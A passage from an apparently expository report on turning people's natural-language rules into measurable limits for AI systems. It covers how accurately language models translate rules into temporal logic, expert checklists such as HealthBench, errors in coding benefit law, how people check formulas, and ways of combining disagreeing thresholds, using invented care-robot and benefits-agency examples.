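In the first study, 12 people planned a vacation, a wedding or a dinner party. Each used four versions of the system in random order: one with both hard and soft constraints, one with only soft constraints, one with only hard constraints, and one with neither. They rated the full version as more useful and satisfying than the hard-only version and the version with neither. Its ratings did not differ significantly from those of the soft-only version, although people needed fewer rounds of corrections with the full version. The study therefore gives little evidence that formal checking made people more satisfied, but with 12 participants it could easily have missed a difference.

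Six participants also said they were more frustrated when the system misread a hard constraint or missed a violation. One called it a "deal breaker" that the system kept failing to check a single hard rule. Offering users a hard constraint that the tool then fails to enforce may be worse than offering only a best-effort one.

Six professionals, including a grant accountant and a construction superintendent with 32 years' experience, then tried the system on planning tasks from their own work. They relied mostly on hard constraints, and the checker failed more often than in the first study. Temporal logic handles rules about order well, such as "paint the walls before installing the toilet". But it uses statements that are true or false at each step, such as "the walls are painted", and can't add up prices to check a rule like "stay within a $3500 budget". "At least one faculty speaker" requires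 the checker to count people with a particular role, and "permits take one month" requires it to measure time, not just order.

Some of these limits are easy to write as measurable inequalities, such as cost − 3,500 ≤ 0, which a spreadsheet can check. A better tool would send each constraint to a suitable checker and show the user which ones it couldn't check. Lee and colleagues suggest marking the parts that the model checker hasn't verified.

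The professionals also used terms without thinking to explain them. A university program manager used "one year" to mean a nine-month academic year, but the system interpreted it as twelve months. The professionals struggled to remember all their rules because they followed many automatically. Several wanted templates or saved lists of rules, which would bring back some of the structure that ordinary language was supposed to replace.

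### How accurately language models translate rules

Lee and colleagues report 83% accuracy for the translation into temporal logic. This figure measures how closely the text of 36 translated constraints matched versions written by a researcher, so it doesn't show how many had the right meaning. Removing the word "not" from a 40-character formula leaves more than 90% of the text unchanged but can reverse its meaning. One constraint required giving the cook a snack during cooking, but its translation only required giving a snack at some point.

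Accuracy has been much lower in some tests that judge meaning. In *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025), GPT-4o correctly translated only 49 of 112 requirements from two aerospace systems. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) describes a specialized system that wrote well-formed formulas 94% of the time but got the meaning right only 28% of the time. General-purpose models from 2024 got 7% to 15% right on the same test. A program that automatically rejects malformed formulas would not catch well-formed ones with the wrong meaning.

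Accuracy also depends on the model and the wording. *Natural Language Access Control (NLAC)* (2026) tested how well models turned help-desk requests into permissions for computer systems, and found accuracies from 24% to 97%. Several models were almost perfect on simple requests, but only the most capable reliably handled abstract ones.

Most of these tests used models now well behind the best, and current models would probably do better. Newcomb and Ochoa tested six models, including GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 15 requirements. They collected 450 formulas and concluded that such models are becoming viable assistants for this work.

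Even a better model can't recover information that a sentence leaves out. The system in *Executable Governance for AI* (2025) turned AI policy documents into rules that closely matched human versions, but the paper warns that ambiguous wording can produce wrong or incomplete rules. *interwhen* (2026) gives "respond as soon as possible" as an example of a rule that is hard to check. Someone has to replace that phrase with a number of minutes, and if the person writing the rule doesn't, the model may choose the limit without telling them.

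Developers can check the translated rules. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026), a program rejects rules that are malformed, contradictory or empty, and a language model judges whether the rest match the original instructions. The system in *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) writes each rule back as an English sentence, asks a language model whether the source sentence states that rule, and sends doubtful cases to a person.

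These checks are only as reliable as the judge. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, found that language models explained access policies fluently but couldn't work out precisely what the policies allowed. People misread formal rules too, and *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (2025) notes that those without technical training struggle to interpret a checker's examples of violations.

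### Checklists written by experts

No set of rules can cover everything people might ask a chatbot. Calinescu and colleagues say it is hard to know when a set of rules is sufficient, and they quote Alan Turing on the impossibility of writing rules for every circumstance. Another approach is to collect many sample conversations and have experts write a separate checklist for each.

OpenAI did this for medicine with HealthBench, published in May 2025. It contains 5,000 conversations about health, and 262 doctors with experience in 60 countries wrote more than 48,000 criteria for judging the chatbot's answers. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. For a user who describes chest pain, an invented checklist might give 10 points for telling them to call an ambulance and take away 8 for suggesting that they wait until morning. A language model, which makes mistakes of its own, decides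 which criteria an answer meets. The score for an answer is then:

score = total points for the criteria it meets / maximum possible points

A doctor who writes a checklist, like one who marks bad days for an insulin pump, doesn't have to define good medical advice in general. Patients can also read an item such as "tells the user to call an ambulance" and disagree with it.

Like the cap on weighted mistakes, though, the overall score lets good results make up for bad ones. If the maximum is 30 points, an answer that earns 26 but loses 8 for telling the user to wait scores 60%, the same as an answer that earns 18 and contains nothing dangerous. A regulator would need to set a separate limit for each of the most serious criteria. HealthBench's 34 consensus criteria, which several doctors agreed on and which apply to many conversations, are a natural starting point.

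Scale AI's PRBench, released in November 2025, extends the approach to law and finance, with 1,100 tasks and about 19,000 criteria from professionals in those fields. Patients and clients could contribute criteria that professionals might not think of, such as whether an answer frightened someone unnecessarily or assumed they could afford a lawyer.

### Public input to behavior documents

AI developers also write general documents about how their models should behave, and some have asked the public for help. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes, and Anthropic trained an experimental model on the result. The public's principles overlapped with Anthropic's by about half, and put more emphasis on impartiality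 and accessibility for people with disabilities.

In 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world to rank possible answers to contentious questions. It compared their rankings with its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, and changed the document in some places where the two differed.

"Be impartial" is about as hard to test as "must not keep accusing honest people here", so after people vote on principles, someone else still has to do most of the work of turning them into measurable limits. Ranked answers are more useful for writing limits because they show which actual answers people consider better. But both companies decided for themselves which suggestions to adopt, and neither project produced a limit on how often a model could break a principle.

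### From a rule to an inequality

A rule covers what should happen in one case, while a measurable limit also needs a maximum for how often the system breaks the rule. Suppose the invented agency's claimants write this rule for its chatbot: when a claimant says they can't afford food, then give them the number for emergency payments within the next two replies, unless the chatbot has already given it. If they allow failures in at most 1% of these conversations, the limit is:

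g = conversations that break the rule / conversations in which the rule applies − 0.01 ≤ 0

Suppose the chatbot has 20,000 conversations in a year. The rule applies in 400 of them, and the chatbot breaks it in 12. The share is 12 out of 400, or 3%, so g is +0.02 and the chatbot fails. If the agency divided by all 20,000 conversations, the share would be 0.06% and the chatbot would pass. The "when" and "unless" parts of the rule determine the right denominator, so the agency shouldn't be free to choose another.

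The agency still has to find the 400 conversations. A claimant might write that "the cupboards are bare", and the chatbot might miss the meaning. If the agency counts cases with a program based on the same language model, the program may miss it too. The conversation is then left out of both parts of the fraction, which makes the chatbot look better than it is. To catch such cases, people need to read a random sample of all conversations, including those in which the program found nothing.

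The limit also has two thresholds (two replies and 1%), and claimants should choose both. They might accept a third reply in return for fewer complete failures. For the care robot, residents would also need a limit on needless calls, because the robot could meet a strict limit on missed fires by calling emergency support whenever anything beeped.

Designers can sometimes enforce a rule directly instead of measuring how often the system breaks it. Calinescu and colleagues propose separate software that blocks calls when the rules forbid them, and also check the robot's design before anyone builds it. In one example, the check showed that a robot busy fetching ingredients could take five minutes to call after a fall, although the limit was four. But such a check covers only falls that the robot notices. If its camera doesn't recognize a person on the floor, the robot can follow every rule and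 never call, so residents also need a limit on the share of falls it fails to detect.

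## Finding and correcting translation errors

The care robot's first rules made it wait before calling for help when someone was unconscious, which nobody wanted. This was a translation error, a difference between what people meant and what the written constraint requires. Programs that look for conflicts between rules miss many of these errors, because a wrong rule can be consistent with all the others.

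A translation error can occur in any part of a measurable inequality. The examples in the table come from the invented benefits agency. "Documented" means researchers have observed people making this kind of error, usually in another field. "Inferred" means the error is easy to make with these formulas, but the evidence that people make it is indirect.

| Part damaged | Error | Example from the invented agency | Sign that reveals it | Evidence |
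|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Wrong event | Claimants object to fraud letters, but the formula counts flags | A flag that a caseworker closes without writing to anyone counts against the limit | Documented |
| Event | Lost exception | The chatbot's rule loses "unless the chatbot has already given the number" | A case that people excused counts as a failure | Documented |
| Event | Proxy taken for the thing itself | "Honest" becomes "the investigator entered 'no fraud'" | People who reread the files disagree with the entries | Documented |
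| Set of cases | Wrong denominator | "Miss at most 5% of fraud" becomes missed frauds divided by all claims, which gives 1% instead of 25% | A model that flags nothing passes, at 4% | Inferred |
| Set of cases | Reversed conditional | The model flags 5% of honest claims, but 62% of flagged claims are honest | The figure changes when fraud becomes rarer, although honest people fare the same | Documented |
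| Set of cases | Average for worst group | The overall rate is 5%, but the rate for second-language claims is 10% | Moving false flags from one group to another leaves the figure unchanged | Inferred |
| Comparison | Ratio for difference | Rates of 10% and 3.8% differ by about 6 points, but one is 2.7 times the other | The verdict depends on whether both rates are small | Inferred |
| Time period | Wrong time span | "Two letters in a year" becomes "in a calendar year", so letters in November and February don't count | Moving the same letters by a few months changes the verdict | Documented |

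A mistranslated formula usually reads well, so most of these signs appear only when someone tries the formula on a case. For example, testing a limit on missed frauds divided by all claims can reveal that a model that flags nothing would pass.

The best-known evidence on reversed conditionals comes from medicine. In 1982 the physician David Eddy reported that about 95 out of 100 doctors put the chance of cancer after a positive mammogram at around 75%, when his figures implied about 8%. They had apparently confused the chance of cancer after a positive test with the chance that a woman with cancer tests positive, which was 79%.

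The only evidence for the ratio error comes from how software developers borrowed the four-fifths rule. A claimants' group that asks for "a gap of at most 20%" could easily get a ratio when it meant a difference. An organizer can find out which one the group means by asking whether members object to rates of 1% and 2%, then to rates of 61% and 62%. Someone who objects only to the first pair is thinking of a ratio.

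### "If", "when" and "always"

Even people who work with requirements for a living disagree about whether "if A then B" also means "B only if A". In *How Do Practitioners Interpret Conditionals in Requirements?* (Fischbach, Frattini and colleagues, 2021), 104 practitioners read 12 conditional sentences about a car's automatic door, aerospace systems and abstract events, and said what should happen if each condition is not met. Of the 1,248 answers, 51% were that the sentence doesn't cover that case, and 46.9% were that the result must then not happen. The other 2.1% were an answer that the researchers had included to catch careless readers.

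Even when people knew the system, their answers split almost evenly on whether "if" meant "only if". For the car door, which everyone could picture, 54% of the answers took it that way, while 55% of the answers for the abstract events did not.

Suppose a care home's residents write "when the smoke alarm sounds, call emergency support". About half of these practitioners would probably read the sentence as also forbidding a call when there is no alarm, so they would see no need for a separate limit on needless calls. An engineer from the other half would measure only missed calls, so nothing would limit needless ones. The EARS sentence patterns don't solve this. Fischbach and colleagues point out that the patterns' developers propose reading every conditional as "if and only if", but about half of the practitioners don't read conditionals that way.

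The practitioners also disagreed about timing. For one sentence with "when", 34 thought the two events should happen together, 43 thought the second should follow immediately, and 19 thought it could come at any later time. They agreed more about "while", which most took to mean "at the same time". More than half of them chose the same combination of timing and "if" or "only if" for only two of the 12 sentences. Nearly all were non-native speakers of English, so native speakers might agree more often, but many real requirements also have non-native readers.

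The researchers' remedy is to show people the negative case and ask whether they meant it. For the care home, the question would be "There is no alarm and the robot calls anyway. Has it broken the rule?"

Formal notation removes this kind of ambiguity, but people make mistakes when they write and read it. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) began studying these mistakes after a talk on robot planning in which the speaker made an error while introducing temporal logic, and neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. They tested students in a university logic course and 29 researchers who had used the notation before. The students got 47% of translations from English into formulas wrong in each of two years, and the researchers got 28% wrong. Translating formulas into English was easier. The students got 23% wrong in one year and 24% in the other, and the researchers got 15% wrong.

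The most common mistake in writing formulas was leaving out "always". Without it, "if the smoke alarm sounds, the robot calls" applies only to the first moment after someone switches the robot on, so a robot that ignored every later alarm would still satisfy the formula.

Many people also misread "until". In standard temporal logic, "payments continue until a caseworker has read the file" requires a caseworker to read the file eventually. Half of the students in one year and 9 of the 11 in the next missed this kind of requirement when they translated formulas into English. A claimant who relied on such a translation wouldn't learn that the formula requires the agency to read every file.

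Language models can now write the formulas, but someone still has to check them. If trained people misread 15% to 24% of short formulas, a second trained reader is a weak safeguard.

### When people turn law into software

Benefit law is a close parallel to the invented agency because programmers have been turning it into software for decades. Colorado's benefits system asked people who applied for food assistance whether they were "beggars". *Code-ifying the Law* (Escher, Bilik and colleagues, 2024) reports that the word doesn't appear in any of the relevant laws or administrative materials. The legal scholar Danielle Citron argued in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that programmers inevitably alter rules when they code them, in ways that the public and the courts can't review. By her account, Colorado's programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into the system between 2004 and 2007.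 They probably didn't intend to change the law, since *The Automated Administrative State* (2020) attributes the wrong rules in benefits systems mostly to mistakes and inattention.

Escher and colleagues watched such errors arise. They gave 15 small teams an excerpt from the US bankruptcy code and up to five hours to turn it into an online advice tool. The excerpt covers three kinds of debt that bankruptcy doesn't normally cancel: student loans, family support payments and debts from fraud. Bankruptcy can cancel student loans if repaying them would cause the borrower "undue hardship". A correct tool has to consider each debt separately.

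Only 2 of the 15 tools got the structure right. Some stopped as soon as a user reported owing child support, so a user who also had student loans would never hear about the exception. Others implied that people could escape a fraud debt by enrolling in school. One of the nine teams made up only of computer scientists got the structure right, as did one of the six teams that each included a law student. With so few teams, the experiment can't rule out that legal knowledge helps, but that knowledge clearly wasn't enough.

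"Undue hardship" led to other errors. Most courts ask, among other things, whether the borrower could maintain a "minimal" standard of living while repaying the loan. Many of the law students replaced this with the federal poverty line, because a program can check a number. But courts have canceled the loans of people above that line, so the tools were stricter than the law. This is the proxy error from the table, and the students who made it knew the phrase was ambiguous. Two teams without a law student copied a definition from disability law, where "undue hardship" concerns employers. Another left out the exception.

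The participants didn't notice the errors in their tools. Of the 19 computer scientists, 16 would have put theirs on a legal advice website, and 15 would have let court clerks use it to decide cases. Four of the six law students accepted the website use, but none accepted the use by clerks.

Several law students explained the statute correctly to their partners, but their outlines and flowcharts often didn't specify what the tool should do after a user answered "yes". The computer scientists treated these documents as final, and some ignored corrections that the law students later made aloud. In half of the mixed teams, the law student took no part in testing. In the one mixed team that succeeded, the partners kept explaining the law and the code to each other. The participants were mostly students working for an afternoon, so their error rate is weak evidence about experienced companies.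 But the handoff from law student to computer scientist is much like the one from claimants to an engineer, and it seems sensible for the people who supplied the meaning to take part in the testing.

Established projects can lose exceptions too. *Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) presents a programming language for law in which programmers write the general rule first and its exceptions afterward, as lawmakers do. Ordinary code often puts the exceptions first, as a reviewer of coded regulations remarked in *Eiger* (2022), so it is harder to compare with the law line by line.

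Merigoux and colleagues used Catala to code the French family benefits, compared the results with the government's online calculator, and found no differences. But the calculator didn't cover children in the care of social services, so the researchers also read its source code. France caps the income of families who receive these benefits, but the cap doesn't apply to families with one child in the overseas territories, and the researchers found that the calculator's developers had missed this exception. The comparison hadn't revealed the error because the researchers evidently hadn't tested such a family.

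### Whether showing people the formula helps

Experiments suggest that an organizer won't catch many errors by showing people the finished formula, perhaps in plain English, and asking whether it matches what they meant.

In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people to judge rules for a robot in a game of capture the flag. The researchers wrote the rules in signal temporal logic, a temporal logic that also handles quantities and time limits. For each of 30 game boards, participants decided whether every path that obeyed the rules would win, which meant bringing back a flag without getting caught. If not, they said whether no path could obey the rules or some path could obey them and still lose.

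Participants' average accuracy was 45%. Half of the rule sets were valid, so someone who approved every one without reading it would have scored about 50%. Participants tended to approve, so they usually judged valid rules correctly but missed most of the rules that allowed the robot to lose, which are the ones a safety check needs to catch. Siu and colleagues suggest that people stopped checking once they found one winning path, although a single losing path is enough to make the rules unsafe.

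Participants saw some rules as formulas, some as indented English and some as decision trees. They preferred the English, but the format made no significant difference to how well they judged the rules. The 13 people who knew formal methods tended to score somewhat higher, but they were just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. The researchers also reviewed 25 papers that called this kind of logic interpretable, and none had tested the claim on people other than the authors.

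A follow-up, *STL* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), tested whether practice and feedback would help. Its 55 participants answered a simpler question with two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%. One group only read the rules. The second also drew example paths before answering, and the third also got feedback on whether each path obeyed the rules. The groups scored 62%, 66% and 67%, and the differences were not significant. The groups that drew paths took 36 to 40 minutes on average, compared with 20 for the group that only read. Each group had fewer than 20 people, so the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit, but even 67% is far too low for a safety check.

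The examples people drew could also mislead them. When the rules were unsafe, people who wrongly approved them were more likely to have drawn paths that obeyed the rules. Presumably they had found a few paths that obeyed the rules and won, and assumed that the rest would win too. One participant had a better method, which was to imagine the robot was trying to lose. Hurley and colleagues suggest that programs could automatically find paths that obey the rules but lose, and show them to people.

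The Catala researchers tested a different group of readers, 18 law graduate students in Paris with no programming experience. The students read code for part of a US tax law on profits from selling a home. The researchers had planted a bug in the code by replacing a "less than or equal to" sign with "greater than or equal to". After a question-and-answer session, seven students said they could certify that the code did exactly what the law required, and two of those seven spotted the bug.

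Merigoux and colleagues call this result very encouraging, given that the students had a two-hour introduction. But five of the seven students vouched for code that contained a basic error. With so few people and only one bug, the true detection rate could be from about 4% to 71%. The students were French and didn't know American tax law, so claimants who read a formula for their own complaint might do better. They might also do worse, by reading their own idea of fairness into the formula, as many people did with the hiring rules in an earlier survey.

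Researchers don't all write inequalities in the same direction, so a reversed sign is a realistic error. An engineer who copies a formula from one paper and a test from another could approve only the models that break the limit. Readers may miss the error, but anyone who tries the formula on a model that clearly breaks the limit will notice it.

People with no training in logic have done better at a related task. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), online participants used an interface to read and build temporal-logic queries about how an AI agent drives, and most of their answers were right. Their main mistakes were confusing "behind" with "in front of" and ignoring extra conditions. They probably did better largely because they described particular behavior they wanted to find, while Siu's participants had to think of everything the rules allowed. If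 so, organizers should ask people to judge particular cases and leave the search for unusual consequences to engineers and programs.

### Choosing cases that expose errors

Easy cases expose few errors. Suppose the invented agency's claimants say that the model shouldn't flag more than 6% of honest claims, "whichever language people file in". Two engineers translate this separately:

- First formula: g = honest claims flagged / all honest claims − 0.06 ≤ 0
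- Second formula: g = honest claims flagged / all claims flagged − 0.06 ≤ 0

The organizer then makes up three small years, each with 1,000 honest claims, and asks the claimants which they would accept.

| Invented year | Second-language honest claims flagged | Other honest claims flagged | Frauds caught | Claimants' verdict | First formula | Second formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 of 200 | 40 of 800 | 50 | Acceptable | Passes, at 5% | Fails, at 50% |
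| B | 20 of 200 | 24 of 800 | 50 | Unacceptable | Passes, at 4.4% | Fails, at 47% |
| C | 16 of 200 | 64 of 800 | 50 | Unacceptable | Fails, at 8% | Fails, at 62% |

Year C is bad by any measure, so it reveals neither error. Year A shows that the second formula's conditional is reversed. Year B shows that the first formula is wrong to use an average, because the model flags 10% of honest second-language claims that year. A formula that takes the higher of the two groups' rates and subtracts 0.06 matches the claimants' verdict in all three years.

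The organizer needs whole years like these as well as single events. Asking whether one letter counts as an accusation can reveal that the translation counts the wrong event or has lost an exception, but it can't reveal a wrong denominator, because a single letter has no denominator.

Years A and B are also where the two formulas disagree, and programs can search for such cases. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) describes a system in which a language model translates a sentence into temporal logic, and a program then finds sequences of events that satisfy one version of the formula but not another. Someone who can't read either formula can still say which of those sequences should be allowed.

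Older methods for learning a formula from a user's answers also require the user to judge whether a complete formula is right and, if it isn't, to give an example that shows why. This takes expertise that most people lack. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) presents a method for users who know what a system should do but can't write it in temporal logic. They answer questions that distinguish between possible formulas. *Feedback Makes Perfect* (2026) similarly aims to let people check and correct a formal rule without reading its syntax.

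Examples can help experts too. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes a tool that shows examples of behavior fitting a formula. The researchers already knew logic, but they still used the tool to correct their own formulas for dangerous traffic situations. They were reporting their own experience rather than a controlled test, and it isn't yet clear how much any of these tools would help a group of benefit claimants.

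### A checking procedure

These findings suggest a procedure that the agency could follow before it relies on a limit:

1. Have people judge borderline cases, separately from one another, before they see any formula. Include single events and whole years, and some cases in which the rule's "if" or "when" doesn't apply.
2. Have two translators write formulas from the people's own words, without consulting each other.
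3. Compare both formulas with the verdicts, look for new cases on which the formulas disagree, and take those cases back to the people.
4. Plant errors in copies of the corrected formula and measure how many the reviewers find.
5. After every correction, run all the cases again.

Nobody appears to have tested the whole procedure on limits for an AI system. The first step has only indirect support, from evidence that people do poorly with whole sets of rules but better with particular behavior. Collecting verdicts first is meant to guard against people's tendency to approve whatever they are shown.

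If a formula gives the wrong verdict on one borderline case in ten, testing it on 10 randomly chosen borderline cases has about a 65% chance of exposing the error, and testing it on 20 has about an 88% chance. Cases chosen because two translators' formulas disagree on them should work better, but only for errors that one of the translators avoided.

The French calculator is evidence for the second step, although it is a single example and the discovery depended on reading the code. Two translators can also make the same mistake. If each has a roughly even chance of taking "if" to mean "only if", as the survey of practitioners suggests, they will agree about half the time, and the ambiguity will go unnoticed. A third translator would reduce that to about a quarter. Asking people about the negative case takes less work and doesn't depend on translators happening to disagree.

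A mismatch in the third step may come from a wrong formula, an unclear description of the case, or a kind of case people hadn't thought about before. Suppose the claimants call a year unacceptable because one group's rate was 7%, then learn that the group had only 14 honest claims and the model flagged one of them. They might decide that the limit should apply only to larger groups. That would change the limit itself, so the organizer should record it as the claimants' decision, not as the engineer's correction.

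The fourth step has a long history in software engineering, where it is called error seeding. Suppose the agency plants eight errors, and the reviewers find six of them (75%) along with three real errors. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, those three are about 75% of the real errors, so there were about four in total and about one remains. This assumption is optimistic, because people tend to plant the kinds of errors they already know about. For limits written by non-experts, the only close evidence is the Catala test, which involved a single bug.

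Reviewers should know that some copies contain errors, but some copies should be correct so that reviewers can't succeed by rejecting everything. Siu and colleagues also suggest showing people several versions and asking which one is right, because they then have no single rule to approve. Another option is to use the participant's trick from the robot game and ask, "How could the agency obey this limit and still do what you complained about?" Neither suggestion has much evidence behind it, but both take little effort to try.

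The last step is good practice because a correction can easily break something that worked before. Rechecking the old cases will reveal this without more work from the claimants. But the old cases can't cover situations that arose after people judged them. If the agency starts sending fraud warnings by text message, for example, someone has to ask the claimants whether a text counts as a letter.

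## Combining limits from people who disagree

Careful checking can show that a formula matches what a group of claimants meant, but it can't settle the limit when they want different things, as they often will. In the credit-rating study, Luo and colleagues found no agreement on thresholds. An organizer then has to decide whose answers count and how to combine them, and may find that no system can meet the combined limit.

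### Who takes part

At the invented benefits agency, honest claimants whom the model flags have the most at stake, and an organizer can easily miss them. If the model flags 5% of honest claimants, a random sample of 20 honest claimants has a 36% chance of including no one who was flagged. The organizer has to look for flagged claimants, for example through appeals or advice centers.

The people who volunteer often differ from the people affected. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit that passes surplus food from shops to charities. They wanted donors, charities, volunteer drivers and the nonprofit's staff to design the matching algorithm together. They recruited everyone except the staff through the nonprofit's email list, and had 23 participants. All but one were white, and 14 of the 16 who answered a survey had a degree. No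 food recipients took part, because the researchers thought recipients knew too little about how the food reached them and the nonprofit had no contact details for them. Charity staff spoke for them instead.

People who speak for others can be wrong about them. The nonprofit's staff had assumed that drivers cared most about short trips, but some drivers gave equal weight to the charities' needs. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), a study of a city's algorithms, also had others speak for citizens, choosing city staff, ombudsmen and civil-society groups because they understood how such systems affect citizens. These participants can probably follow a discussion of error rates more easily than most claimants, but they may hear mainly from people who complain.

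Others, such as a minister or the company that supplies the model, can block the result even if they don't take part. The organizer should ask for their conditions first. If the agency will reject any model that catches less than half of all fraud, claimants should know this before they negotiate.

### How three teams negotiated

Before the credit-rating study, some of the same researchers tested whether people could agree on a metric. In *EARN Fairness*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025) recruited 18 people without AI training and used the same German credit records. Each person spent an hour exploring eight metrics, ranked their top three and set thresholds.

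Seven people put conditional statistical parity first, six chose counterfactual fairness and five chose consistency (two people had joint favorites). The largest gap they would tolerate between groups ranged from 0% to 30%, with an average of 9.3%. Only two people gave the same thresholds for all three categories of metric. (The paper says nobody did, but its own table includes the pair.)

The researchers then formed three teams of six and put people with similar preferences in different teams so that each team would have something to negotiate. One person didn't attend. Each team had an hour to reach a unanimous decision without the researchers' help.

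- Team 1 voted out the less popular options until three members favored conditional statistical parity and three favored counterfactual fairness. They agreed to use conditional statistical parity first, and counterfactual fairness if somebody complained.
- In Team 2, everyone explained their choices and nobody changed their mind. A vote failed because the team would accept only a unanimous result. They settled on conditional statistical parity, followed by both counterfactual fairness and consistency.
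- Team 3 held a debate, which a few members dominated. They chose counterfactual fairness first, then conditional statistical parity.

All three teams reached agreement by adding metrics. If the researchers had given three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third, conditional statistical parity would have won with 36 points, against 23 for consistency and 21 for counterfactual fairness. A combination satisfies more people, but each metric is another limit for the model to meet. The teams also put their metrics in order with "first" and "then", but a set of inequalities has no order, so an engineer would have to go back and ask whether a model that passes the first test and fails the second is acceptable.

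The teams had to agree only on metrics, which was probably easier than agreeing on limits, because a group can use two people's favorite metrics but can't set its limit at both 0% and 30%. All 18 participants also took the role of borrowers, so nobody argued for the bank.

### Letting models of people vote

Lee and colleagues replaced negotiation with voting. Participants compared 40 to 50 pairs of charities and said which should get a donation. Software turned each person's answers into a model of their priorities, and some people also wrote their own scoring rules. For every new donation, each person's model ranks the charities, and the Borda rule turns the rankings into points. With three charities, the top one gets two points, the next gets one and the last gets none. If one model ranks them A, B, C and another ranks them B, C, A, B wins with three points.

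Nearly all participants thought some groups should have more votes than others. On average they gave the nonprofit's staff 46% of the votes, the charities 24%, the drivers 19% and the donors 11%. The researchers tested the result on five months of past donations. The half of the charities that received least would have got about 20% of the donations, compared with about 5% under the human dispatchers, and the typical trip would have been slightly shorter.

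A vote like this picks the best available option, but that option may still not be good enough. Claimants could use such a vote to choose among models that already meet their limits. Lee and colleagues think participants would find it hard to benefit from giving false answers, because each person's model votes on many decisions that nobody can predict. A vote on a single threshold lacks this protection.

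More recent work often averages people's answers. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) averages the weights that different people give to each consideration, and mentions fairer or less easily manipulated rules as alternatives. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, studied averaging in a population split into a majority and a minority with opposing views. Even when everyone answered honestly, a minority of 30% would win less than 30% of the disputed cases. When people misreported their views to get their way, either no stable outcome existed or the majority won every dispute.

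### Five thresholds and one limit

Suppose five of the invented agency's claimants set limits of 0%, 2%, 3%, 5% and 20% on the share of honest claims the model may flag.

| Rule | Resulting limit | Who can manipulate it |
|---|---|---|
| Strictest answer | 0% | Anyone who wants a lower limit, by naming a lower number |
| Average | 6% | Anyone whose answer can still move: the person at 20% can say 90% and get 20% |
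| Median | 3% | Usually no single claimant, but whoever picks the participants can |
| Separate limit for each group | 2% for second-language claims, 5% for others | Whoever defines the groups |
| Negotiation | Probably between 0% and 20% | Confident speakers and people who can afford to walk away |

If the agency uses the strictest answer as the limit, nobody has to accept more harm than they said they would. But this gives every participant a veto, and here the claimant's answer of 0% rules out any realistic model. If that claimant objects to a particular act, such as stopping rent money before anyone has read the file, the agency can ban that act separately, and the claimant may then accept some flags.

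The median is much harder to manipulate than the average. If the claimant at 20% says 90%, the median is still 3%. If the claimant at 5% says 1%, the median falls to 2%, which is further from what they want. *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness* (Moulin, 1980) showed that strategic considerations favor the median when each person has one favorite result and likes others less the further they are from it. Not everyone has such preferences. A claimant who thinks a model is worth having only if it catches a lot of fraud might prefer 5%, then no model at all, then 2%.

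*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) suggests setting thresholds with median-based rules and choosing metrics with voting methods that represent different groups. How to choose metrics and thresholds together is an open problem.

If the five answers are maximums, 3% is the loosest limit that a majority would accept. The claimants who answered 0% and 2% would face more false flags than they said they could tolerate, which is a poor result if they belong to the group the model flags most. The agency could also raise the median to 5% by inviting two more people who would accept 20%.

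Setting a separate limit for each group protects a group that would otherwise be outvoted. Suppose second-language claimants gave the answers 0%, 2% and 3%, so their limit is the median, 2%. The other two claimants answered 5% and 20%, and the organizer takes the lower answer when there is no middle one, so their limit is 5%. These limits allow the model to flag honest people in the second group more than twice as often as in the first, so the second group may object.

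Negotiation can produce results that no formula would. The claimants might accept a limit of 5% if a caseworker phones people before sending a fraud letter, and only 2% otherwise. But a claimant who is waiting for rent money can't hold out as long as an official on a salary.

The median seems the best default for combining thresholds into a single number, with a separate limit for any group that suffers much more than the rest. The organizer should announce the rule before anyone names a threshold. Otherwise, each of the five claimants can work out which rule favors them and argue for it.

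### When no system can meet every limit

People can agree on every limit separately and still end up with an infeasible set, one that no system can fully satisfy. The care robot's timed rules clashed this way, and fairness limits can clash because of simple arithmetic.

In the invented agency's later year, 10% of claims in district A were fraudulent, compared with 2% elsewhere. The model flagged 5% of honest claims and missed 20% of fraud in both places. Suppose residents also want a flag to be equally reliable in both. Four quantities matter:

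- p is the share of claims that are fraudulent.
- FPR and FNR are the false-positive and false-negative rates, here 5% and 20%.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flags that are correct.

Out of all claims, a share p(1 − FNR) are correct flags and a share (1 − p)FPR are wrong flags. Dividing the wrong flags by the correct ones gives:

(1 − PPV)/PPV = (1 − p) · FPR / (p · (1 − FNR))

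Solving for FPR gives the equation that Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used to show the conflict:

FPR = p/(1 − p) · (1 − PPV)/PPV · (1 − FNR)

In district A there are 0.9 × 0.05 / (0.1 × 0.8) = 0.56 wrong flags for each correct one, so 1/1.56, or 64%, of flags are correct. Elsewhere there are 0.98 × 0.05 / (0.02 × 0.8) = 3.06 wrong flags for each correct one, so only 25% of flags are correct. If the error rates are equal and above zero, the share of correct flags must differ when the fraud rates differ.

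Better engineering can't remove this conflict while the model still makes mistakes. Outside district A, the model flags 441 honest claims. For 64% of its flags there to be correct, it would also have to flag 784 fraudulent claims, but only 180 exist. It could instead reach 64% by flagging just 0.9% of honest claims outside district A, but honest people in district A would then be more than five times as likely to be flagged as honest people elsewhere.

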